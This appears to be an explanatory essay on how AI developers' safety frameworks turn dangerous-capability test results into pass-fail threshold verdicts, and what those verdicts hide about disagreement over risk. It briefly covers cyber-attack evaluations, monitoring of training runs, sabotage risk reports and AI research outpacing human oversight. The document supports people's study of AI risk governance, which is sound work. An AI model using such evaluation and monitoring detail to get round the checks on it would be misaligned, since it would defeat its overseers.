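# Pass-fail capability thresholds and hidden disagreement about AI risk

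## How safety frameworks turn test results into a yes or no

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for and manages severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google has one too. These frameworks cover risks such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or speeding up AI research until people can no longer oversee it.

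Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards once the developer judges that a model has reached it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It similarly defines the thresholds as capability levels "which would pose severe risk and require new robust mitigations".

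The verdict is a yes-or-no judgement about whether a model has reached a threshold. Two specialists can sign the same verdict while disagreeing about how quickly the next model will improve, or about how many people could die if things went badly. People who work on these policies are divided over whether a verdict is enough, or whether developers should also publish estimates of harm or a written account of the risk.

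### One model, from threat model to release

OpenAI took a model called Astra through the whole process more or less in public in August and September 2026, so it is a convenient example.

The process starts with a threat model, a description of who or what could cause a catastrophe and how. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm and a way to measure the ability involved. The harm must also be severe, beyond what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

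For cyber attacks, OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, using tools, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI worries that a single actor with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

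OpenAI then runs automated dangerous-capability tests on every covered model. It sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a finished model. If the scores are inconclusive, slower work can follow, such as laboratory studies or evaluations by outside organisations.

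The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group considers them alongside everything else it knows, including how far it trusts the tests, in what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment". It can then find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations.

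The committee's finding reduces a range of opinion to one word, and none of the options it chooses from includes a probability. Suppose one member thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model is Critical and another thinks there is a 95 percent chance. Both can vote yes if the more doubtful member considers 30 percent enough for a danger of that size. The standard of proof is how probable it must be that a model has crossed a threshold before the developer acts as if it has. OpenAI describes its own standard in phrases. For example, it starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold.

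Those phrases can cover very different levels of confidence, as OpenAI's statements about Astra show. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" Critical ability. By 1 September, after more evaluations, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra "meets" the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's confidence clearly rose in between, but an outsider cannot tell from the wording whether it went from 10 percent to 60 or from 60 to 99.

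The last step is to apply safeguards. OpenAI's written rule for a Critical model is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate protections. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20 percent more computing. On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, the company released the model to the public, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching the critical levels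 that its drafters had only imagined.

A developer in doubt can also record a no. In February Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it conceded in the same notice that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI, by contrast, began treating its model as a possible yes when it could not rule a threshold out. In practice the two companies' responses differed less than their verdicts, because Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much as it would have had to do after a yes.

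### What a verdict compresses

Risk analysts have a standard way of writing down the fuller picture. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who worked on the safety of nuclear plants, proposed it in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each possible course of events gives a triplet made up of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and the damage $x_i$ it would do. The risk is the complete set of triplets:

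$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}$$

Adding together the probabilities of all scenarios that do the same amount of damage gives a risk distribution. It shows the probability that a person or group assigns to each size of harm, from none to the worst. The example below uses invented numbers for an imaginary model over one year.

| Deaths | Probability of exactly this outcome | Probability of more deaths than this |
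|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 8% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0% |

Plotting the right-hand column gives an exceedance curve, a graph of the probability that harm will be greater than each given size. To calculate it, start from the worst outcome and add up probabilities on the way down. In symbols, for a harm $X$ and a level $x$,

$$G(x) = P(X > x) = \sum_{i:\,x_i > x} p_i$$

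Expected harm is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, and it equals the area under the exceedance curve. In this example it is about 1,020 deaths, and about 1,000 of those come from the bottom row, which has a probability of 0.1 percent. That small probability of the very largest harms is the tail risk. Raising it to 0.2 percent would nearly double the expected harm while barely changing the rest of the table. Kaplan and Garrick made a related point when they warned against reducing risk to probability multiplied by damage, because a rare disaster and a steady run of small accidents can give the same product.

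A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and size of harm, such as "no more than one chance in 10,000 a year of over 1,000 deaths." The imaginary model fails this threshold because its chance of exceeding 1,000 deaths is one in 1,000. Someone has to estimate at least part of the curve to apply such a limit, whereas testers applying a capability threshold only need to judge what the model can do, which is much easier to examine in a laboratory. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is partway between the two, because it gives the size of harm that matters but the accompanying thresholds refer only to a "meaningful" increase in the risk of that harm.

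Uplift connects capability to harm. It is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already had. If 5 in 100 novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure using ordinary resources, and 25 in 100 can complete it with the model's help, the uplift is 20 percentage points. A model that provides alarming facts may give almost no uplift if those facts are available in any library.

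### The thresholds side by side

The table below paraphrases the thresholds for cyber attacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. It draws on version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in effect since July 2026), version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) and OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company is now rewriting.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
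|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and executes novel attacks from a broad goal | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
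| **Biology** | Known weapons: significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and use them. Novel weapons: lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | High: gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale |
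| **AI research** | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further | High: equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Acceleration: has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Automation: can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

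The three documents also give their thresholds different force. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 in response to what it calls a collective action problem among developers. Its thresholds are now in a table that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. Google has added "tracked" levels below its main ones for some dangers, to catch harm that would be significant but not severe. OpenAI has a second set of risk tiers, written with legal duties in mind, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, although OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

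In biology, all three companies set a threshold for actors of modest skill or means, although "low to medium resourced" could include a trained chemist whom OpenAI would not call a novice. Their thresholds for AI research differ more. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold speed-up, and Google's acceleration level specifies no multiple. The doubling is also a bigger step than it sounds, because if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined), two years' progress in one year is a gain of about 81-fold.

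Anthropic revised this threshold again in July to settle what happens if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles grow, so that overall progress holds steady or slows. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect that. Someone interested in how much work AI had taken over from human researchers could conclude from the same facts that the threshold had been crossed.

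### Two kinds of cyber threshold

For cyber attacks, OpenAI's threshold describes what the model can do, while Google's describes how much harm the model's help would be expected to add. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold without triggering Google's, even though the two describe roughly the same danger. Their comparison used an earlier version of Google's framework, but the cyber wording has not changed since.

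The arithmetic they propose shows how this can happen. For each route of attack $j$, take the number of attempts a year ($N_j$), the probability that an attempt succeeds ($P_j$) and the harm per success ($h_j$). The harm added by AI is the difference between the world with it and the world without it, summed over all routes:

$$\Delta E[H] = \sum_j \left( N_j^{\text{AI}} P_j^{\text{AI}} h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0} \right)$$

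In an invented example of a single route to harm, attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim 5 million dollars, so the expected harm is 500 million dollars a year. A new model then doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate. Expected harm rises to 2 billion dollars a year, of which the model added 1.5 billion.

If the model did this by running whole intrusions against reasonably hardened networks, it meets OpenAI's High wording once testers are satisfied that it can run them. Under Google's wording, somebody still has to decide whether $1.5 billion a year is "severe scale". That figure is far below OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. The answer under Google's wording can also change without any change to the model, if the number of attackers changes or defenders fix their systems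 faster or slower.

Real inputs would be much less certain than these. Anterola and colleagues use one estimate that puts the world's annual damage from cybercrime at about 500 billion dollars, with a 90 percent interval from 100 billion to a trillion. They describe their own values for attack volumes and success rates as illustrative.

The contrast is probably smaller in practice than on paper. Google also relies on capability tests, which it calls early warning evaluations, and it defines its critical levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Its assessors start from the same sort of evidence as OpenAI's, but they must also judge what people would do with the model, and two assessors who agree on every test score can disagree about that.

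OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at Google, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided, and the 2026 rewrite dropped the category. A model with Astra's abilities would therefore be Critical under OpenAI's framework, could fall above or below Google's threshold, and would not be judged against any cyber threshold under Anthropic's policy.

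### More dangerous than what?

Uplift and added harm are both measured against a baseline, and the companies use different baselines. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, and measures the acceleration of AI research against 2024. Google's baseline for misuse is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel biological and chemical weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anterola and colleagues record no stated baseline for OpenAI's cyber thresholds, although the framework's general criteria for tracking a danger mention the tools of 2021.

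If each new model were compared only with the one before it, risk could grow a lot through many small increases without any model crossing a threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but if companies fix their baselines at different dates, their verdicts aren't comparable.

Companies also make a second comparison, usually after the verdict, when they decide which safeguards are enough. They consider marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company's own strict safeguards achieve less because attackers can use the rival's model instead. Google considers marginal risk when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires after confirming that a rival has released such a model, if it publicly acknowledges the change,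 judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk. It also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model accounts for only a small share of the total.

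That last commitment addresses a weakness in the argument. If five companies each released a similar model, each could truthfully point to the other four and find its own marginal risk low, but the total risk could still be high.

The same test result can pass or fail depending on the comparison used. Suppose 5 in 100 novices complete the laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, 15 with the best chatbots of 2023, and 25 with the new model. The uplift is 20 percentage points measured from 2021 and 10 measured from 2023, so a company with a threshold of 15 points would find that the model crosses it in the first case but not in the second. If a rival's freely available model also enables 25 novices to complete the procedure, the new model's marginal risk is close to zero, although both uplift figures are unchanged.

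## How the same yes or no can fit very different beliefs

Two companies that use different baselines can reach opposite verdicts on the same model. People can also agree on the baseline, test, threshold and verdict, and still expect very different futures. The following example uses two imaginary assessors, Anna and Ben, and invented numbers.

### Fast or slow progress

A model scores 80 on a dangerous-capability test, and the threshold is 100. Anna and Ben both say the model has not crossed the threshold. The developer will test an improved version in three months and wants to know how likely that version is to cross it.

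Anna expects the score to rise by 6 points and Ben expects 15. Neither is certain, so each describes the possible gains with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which has a mean (the central guess) and a standard deviation (a measure of how far off that guess could be). Anna's standard deviation is 3 points, which means she sees about a two-in-three chance of a gain between 3 and 9. Ben's is 9 points. The new version crosses the threshold if the gain is more than 20 points, so the next step is to count how many standard deviations lie between each mean and 20:

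$$z_{\text{Anna}} = \frac{20 - 6}{3} \approx 4.67 \qquad z_{\text{Ben}} = \frac{20 - 15}{9} \approx 0.56$$

Anna's forecast puts the threshold 4.67 standard deviations above the mean, which under a normal distribution gives about a 1.5 in a million chance of a crossing within three months. Ben's forecast puts it 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, which gives about a 29 percent chance. Ben therefore thinks a crossing is roughly 190,000 times as likely as Anna does, although they have just signed the same verdict.

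Ben's greater uncertainty matters about as much here as his higher forecast. If Anna kept her forecast of 6 points and adopted Ben's standard deviation, her probability would rise to 6 percent. If she adopted his forecast of 15 points and kept her own standard deviation, it would rise to about 5 percent. So Anna could become far more worried just by being less sure of her forecast, without expecting progress to be any faster on average.

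Anna should probably be less confident. Nobody understands AI progress well enough to justify odds of 1.5 in a million, and the bell curve produces such tiny numbers because it assigns almost no probability to large surprises. If Anna allowed even a 1 percent chance that Ben's forecast was right, her probability would be about 0.3 percent, nearly 2,000 times higher than before. The ratio between their probabilities would also shrink over time. If the gain in each three-month period is independent of the last, Anna's probability that the score will be above 100 after six months is 3 percent and Ben's is 78 percent.

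Something similar happened with a real test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues propose that a model reaches their lowest cyber threshold when it completes the whole attack at least some of the time. GPT-4o, released in August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 in November 2025, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and GPT-5.3 Codex about 11. None of these four completed the attack, so each would have received the same "no". Two months later, GPT-5.5 averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10.

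GPT-4o had a tenth of the other models' computing budget, but increasing the budget tenfold has raised results on this test by at most 59 percent, so the difference in budget can't explain all of the climb. Someone who saw only the verdicts, four noes and then two yeses, would have missed some warning that was visible in the step counts.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that thresholds should be quantitative "so that we know when we are approaching them". That would help with many companies' thresholds, which are only described in words. But it would not resolve the disagreement between Anna and Ben, who already have a numerical threshold and know that the model is exactly 20 points short of it. They disagree about how quickly AI will close that gap, and other people would learn this only if Anna and Ben published their forecasts.

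### The same average harm with a different worst case

Assessors can also agree about the model and the likelihood of an attack but disagree about how bad an attack could get. Suppose Anna and Ben both see a 10 percent chance each year that somebody will use a certain model in a successful attack, and both expect such an attack to kill 1,000 people on average. They then both put the expected harm at 0.1 × 1,000, or 100 deaths a year.

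Anna thinks the toll would be exactly 1,000. Ben thinks that most attacks would kill far fewer people and that a few would kill vastly more. He uses a Pareto distribution, a standard choice for quantities such as the populations of cities, where a handful of cases dwarf the rest. It has a minimum $m$ and an exponent $\alpha$, and a smaller exponent means more extreme cases. If an attack succeeds, the probability that its toll $X$ is greater than $x$ is

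$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } x \ge m, \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{\alpha m}{\alpha - 1}$$

With a minimum of 91 deaths and an exponent of 1.1, the mean is 1,001, almost the same as Anna's. Multiplying each probability by the 10 percent chance of an attack gives the two exceedance curves.

| Deaths | Anna: yearly probability of more | Ben: yearly probability of more |
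|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.0% |
| 500 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 45 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 3.6 in a million |

Attacks that kill over a million people are very rare on Ben's view, but they account for about 39 percent of his expected deaths. (A Pareto distribution has no upper limit, so Ben's also allows for more deaths than there are people. Counting any toll above 8 billion as 8 billion lowers his expected harm from 100 to about 85 deaths a year, and raising the minimum to 107 brings it back.)

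Anna and Ben would agree on the model's abilities and on the expected harm, and differ only in their exceedance curves. When the harm is deaths, engineers call an exceedance curve an FN curve. According to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, they first used FN curves in the 1960s, for nuclear plants. Kaplan and Garrick held that the curve is the risk. They added that a full account needs a family of curves, because analysts are also unsure which curve is right.

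A limit on one point of the curve can also mislead. Under the rule "no more than one chance in a million a year of over a million deaths", the model passes on Anna's estimates and fails on Ben's. Under the rule "no more than a 5 percent chance a year of over 500 deaths", the results are reversed. Some industries manage with such limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures which prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. But aviation regulators can concentrate on how often crashes happen because the number of people on board usually caps the death toll, whereas an attack with a biological weapon has no such natural cap.

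Experience would not quickly show whether Anna or Ben was right. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, describe AI catastrophes with a model that insurers use. If $N(t)$ is the number of harmful events up to time $t$ and $Z_i$ is the loss from event $i$, the total loss is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Anna and Ben agree about $N$ and the average of $Z$, and differ only on how $Z$ is spread out. Both would give ten years without an attack a probability of 35 percent, so a clean record could not favour either view. The first attacks might even mislead people. Ben expects half of all attacks to kill 171 people or fewer, and 93 percent to kill fewer than 1,000. After two or three attacks on that scale, many people would conclude that Anna had been too pessimistic and that the danger was modest, even though Ben had also expected the first attacks to be that small.

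Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of judging future risks only from past experience. They add that analysts cannot write down a distribution of losses until they have some idea of what could go wrong, and that nobody has yet imagined many of the disasters possible with advanced AI. They propose that one group invent detailed scenarios and another, working like insurance underwriters, assign probabilities and losses to them. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, for example by estimating their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

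Disagreements about progress and about the worst case can also multiply. Suppose that harm $Y$ above some very large size $y$ is possible only after a model has crossed a threshold. Then

$$P(Y > y) = P(\text{crossed}) \times P(Y > y \mid \text{crossed})$$

Even if Anna and Ben agreed about the second factor, their forecasts from the previous example would make their estimates of this tail risk differ by a factor of 190,000. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, hypothesises that near a catastrophic threshold, a tipping point past which losses grow explosively, the probability of a crossing and the tail risk become the same quantity. If that is right, people could learn most of what they need to know about the tail from a good forecast of crossings. But companies choose their thresholds by judgement, and may not have put them at such a tipping point.

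### Ratings in place of numbers

A developer that does not want to estimate a curve could rate likelihood and severity in words instead. Many organisations do this with a risk matrix, a table that combines the two ratings into a priority such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these tables mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10 percent.

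A simple matrix shows the problem. In it, a hazard is likely if its probability is above 10 percent a year, and severe if it would kill more than 1,000 people. Hazards that are both are rated "high", those that are only one are rated "medium", and the rest are rated "low". The four hazards below are invented.

| Hazard | Yearly probability | Deaths | Expected deaths a year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
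| Engineered pandemic | 9% | 1,000,000 | 90,000 | Medium |
| Dam failure | 0.001% | 1,001 | 0.01 | Medium |
| Chemical release | 9% | 900 | 81 | Low |
| Factory fire | 11% | 10 | 1.1 | Medium |

The pandemic and the dam failure get the same rating, although the pandemic's expected harm is nine million times greater. Cox calls this range compression. The chemical release gets a lower rating than the factory fire, even though the release's expected harm is more than 70 times greater. Such reversals are most common when the more likely hazards are also less severe. Cox found that a matrix can then be "worse than useless" and lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Catastrophic risks usually follow this pattern, since small incidents are common and disasters are rare.

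Official matrices can make the same mistake. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills ten pounds once a week. An American military standard would arguably rate the small leak as medium risk and the large one as high. Yet the small leak spills more than 52 pounds a week, over five times as much as the large one.

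Cox did not study capability thresholds, and a verdict has a narrower purpose than a matrix. It triggers safeguards and doesn't have to rank one danger against another. But range compression still applies, because two models that have both crossed a threshold can pose very different risks. Adding levels only partly solves this. OpenAI's High and Critical levels divide cyber ability into three bands, but the top band has no upper limit, so every future model more dangerous than Astra will fall into the same band.

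Cox also found that people with the same numbers can give the same risk opposite ratings, because somebody has to judge where each category begins.

### How sure is sure enough

People with the same beliefs can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose Anna and Ben have read the same test results and both think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. Anna treats it as crossed only if that is more likely than not, so she says no. Ben treats it as crossed unless the probability is under 5 percent, so he says yes. They disagree only because the threshold requires a yes or no and their standards of proof differ. Any shared estimate between 5 and 50 percent would split them. More testing would end the dispute only if it moved them both out of that range.

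An outsider would take a no from Ben to mean that he puts the probability below 5 percent, while a no from Anna could mean any probability up to 50 percent.

For the network attack test, Anterola and colleagues offer a more exact standard than phrases such as OpenAI's "cannot rule out". The developer would set the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, run the test, and calculate a confidence interval, which is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The answer is yes if the bottom of that range is above zero. For two successes in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent, so a yes can describe a model that nearly always fails or one that succeeds more often than not. A no can also fit a wide range of success rates, since the same method gives a range from zero to about 31 percent for ten failures in ten attempts.

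A single lucky attempt can still decide the verdict, although Anterola and colleagues say they use the bottom of the interval to prevent this. With the Clopper–Pearson method, which they specify, one success puts the bottom of the interval above zero. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would therefore get a yes in about 40 percent of ten-attempt tests. Anterola and colleagues have a better argument for the rule, which is that no model released before 2026 had completed the attack, so any success marked a real change. They also expected more dispute over a cut-off such as 5 percent, because somebody would have to defend that number.

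The right standard depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed crossing. Someone who acts at 50 percent treats the two as equally bad, while someone who acts at 5 percent treats a missed crossing as 19 times as bad, because at that probability a false alarm is 19 times as likely. So when Anna and Ben give different verdicts, they disagree about how burdensome the safeguards are and how large the harm would be, and more evidence about the model's abilities would not resolve that.

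Weather forecasters have dealt with this problem for decades. A forecast of "rain" or "no rain" serves neither a farmer nor a wedding planner well, because the forecaster has to guess how much each would mind a wrong forecast. Wilks, who studies forecasting at Cornell University, argues that probabilities are essential for separating the forecaster's job from the job of deciding what to do. If Anna and Ben each reported "20 percent", the developer's board or a regulator could choose the standard openly.

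### When the lost detail does no harm

None of this means that a developer always needs the probabilities. Sometimes very different beliefs lead to the same action. Suppose a harm of size $H$ has probability $p$, and a safeguard that costs $C$ would avert a share $r$ of it. Without the safeguard the expected loss is $pH$. With it, the expected loss is the cost plus whatever harm remains, $C + p(1-r)H$. The safeguard is worth buying when the second amount is smaller:

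$$C + p(1-r)H < pH \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p > p^{*} = \frac{C}{rH}$$

Here $p^{*}$ is the break-even probability, the probability of harm above which a safeguard is worth its cost.

Suppose a possible harm would cost 100 billion dollars, and a safeguard that costs 50 million would avert 80 percent of it. The safeguard breaks even if the probability of the harm is 50 million divided by 80 billion, or 0.0625 percent. If Anna puts the probability at 1 percent and Ben puts it at 30 percent, both should buy the safeguard, and they don't need to settle their thirtyfold disagreement first. Now suppose the only available safeguard is a long pause in development, which also averts 80 percent of the harm but costs 10 billion dollars. The break-even probability rises to 12.5 percent. Ben supports the pause because he expects it to avert 24 billion dollars of harm, but Anna does not, because she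 expects it to avert only 800 million.

A yes or no gives people all the information they need for a decision when everyone's probability falls on the same side of the break-even point. But crossing a threshold usually triggers several measures at once, and some can be far more burdensome than others. When OpenAI responded to Astra, it both added monitoring and halted training. A yes might be enough for people to agree on the monitoring, but agreement on the halt depends on numbers that the yes leaves out.

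In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) assessed three American defences against a repeat of the 11 September 2001 hijackings. They calculated how likely an otherwise successful attack had to be for each defence's benefit to equal its cost. A light barrier that protects the cockpit while its door is open costs about 13.5 million dollars a year for the whole fleet and breaks even at a yearly probability of 0.5 percent. Arming pilots breaks even at 2 percent. Air marshals cost 1.2 billion dollars a year and would need more than two such attacks every year to break even. On these figures, an expert who put the yearly chance of such an attack at 3 percent and another who put it at 60 percent should both want the barriers and armed pilots and reject the marshals.

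Regulators also run the calculation the other way and ask how large a benefit would have to be to justify a rule. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends this to agencies that cannot quantify every benefit. Often they need only a lower or an upper bound, because if even the lowest plausible benefit is greater than the cost, the exact figure makes no difference. In one of his examples, an American rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars, the measurable benefits fell short of the costs by at least 200 million dollars on most reasonable assumptions. To justify the rule, the benefits that nobody could measure, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child, had to be worth at least that much.

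Anna puts the probability of a disaster at 1 percent, so the harm would have to reach 1.25 trillion dollars for the pause to be worth its cost. She could therefore come to support the pause without thinking a disaster any more likely, if somebody convinced her that the harm could be more than twelve times as large as she had assumed.

In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that break-even analysis works well in the hardest cases. Agencies fall back on it when they cannot make a good estimate, and Farber sees little reason to trust their upper and lower bounds any more than the estimate. People tend to leave out unlikely disasters. Farber's examples of what they failed to foresee are terrorists using airliners as weapons and a tsunami causing nuclear meltdowns.

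Farber also warns against asking only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. For example, a safeguard might cost 1 billion dollars and fully prevent a harm that has a 95 percent chance of being 100 million dollars and a 5 percent chance of being 100 billion. The harm will very probably be smaller than the cost of the safeguard, but the expected harm is about 5.1 billion dollars, so the safeguard is well worth buying. $H$ in the formula therefore has to be the average over all possible sizes of harm, including the extreme ones. People who accept the same formula but disagree about the extreme harms will often disagree about the break-even probability too.

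Break-even probabilities also help show when a disagreement about the speed of progress matters. Suppose the safeguards for the model that scored 80 take three months to build. If a new version crosses the threshold before they are ready, the developer expects 1 billion dollars of avoidable harm. Starting now costs an extra 50 million dollars, so it is worthwhile if the probability of a crossing is above 5 percent. Ben, who puts that probability at 29 percent, would start now and pay up to about 290 million dollars to do so, while Anna would pay no more than about 1,500 dollars.

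Under a policy where only a yes triggers safeguards, the developer would wait, whichever of them was right. The developer would wait even under OpenAI's more flexible wording, "appears likely to cross", if it is read literally, because a crossing with a 29 percent probability is not likely.

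## The case that thresholds let people act without agreeing on the risk

Defenders of capability thresholds want people like Anna and Ben to agree now on what a developer must do if a model becomes dangerous enough, without first settling when, or whether, that will happen.

Holden Karnofsky set out this case in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and has since changed his mind about fixed thresholds. The primer describes what he calls if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Adopting one, Karnofsky wrote, "does not require agreement on whether major AI risks are imminent".

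### A novice with an expert adviser

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could walk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the skill to make one, and very few of those want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would give the skill to anyone who wanted it.

Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the promise a tripwire. In this case, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person he imagines has a college education and perhaps 50,000 dollars and six months to spend, but no deep expertise.

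Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice. The developer must also make it highly unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The developer needs both protections because users can trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that can't provide both should not release or even store such a model, which probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

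Karnofsky thought this could be "an appealing compromise". People who expect the capability soon would get important safeguards soon, while people who expect it late or never would have to accept little more than the tests. METR, then called ARC Evals, had made the same argument a year earlier in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It called such policies "desirable under both high and low estimates of risk", and hoped to attract both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry.

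### Why the forecast drops out

An invented example shows why this can work. Anna thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model will reach the tripwire in the next few years, and Ben thinks there is a 60 percent chance. They agree that releasing such a model without safeguards would have a 5 percent chance of causing a 100-billion-dollar catastrophe, so the expected harm is 5 billion dollars. Safeguards would cost 1 billion dollars and avert 80 percent of the expected harm, or 4 billion dollars. Testing costs 10 million dollars whether or not a model reaches the tripwire.

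Let $q$ be the probability that a model reaches the tripwire, $D$ the expected harm if it does and has no safeguards, $r$ the share that safeguards avert, $C$ their cost and $K$ the cost of testing. With perfect tests, the promise is worth making if

$$q\,(rD - C) > K$$

The left side is 30 million dollars for Anna (1 percent of 3 billion) and 1.8 billion for Ben. Both amounts are above 10 million, so both should sign. The forecast $q$ multiplies both the benefit and the cost of the safeguards, so it affects only whether the promise is worth the price of the tests. With these numbers, anyone whose $q$ is above about 0.33 percent should sign.

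Whether Anna should sign does depend on $D$. If she thought the unprotected model carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe rather than 5 percent, the safeguards would avert 800 million dollars of expected harm and cost a billion. She should then refuse to sign even if she were certain the capability would arrive tomorrow. People can therefore agree on a conditional promise while disagreeing about the speed of progress, but they still have to agree roughly on how dangerous an unprotected model with the capability would be.

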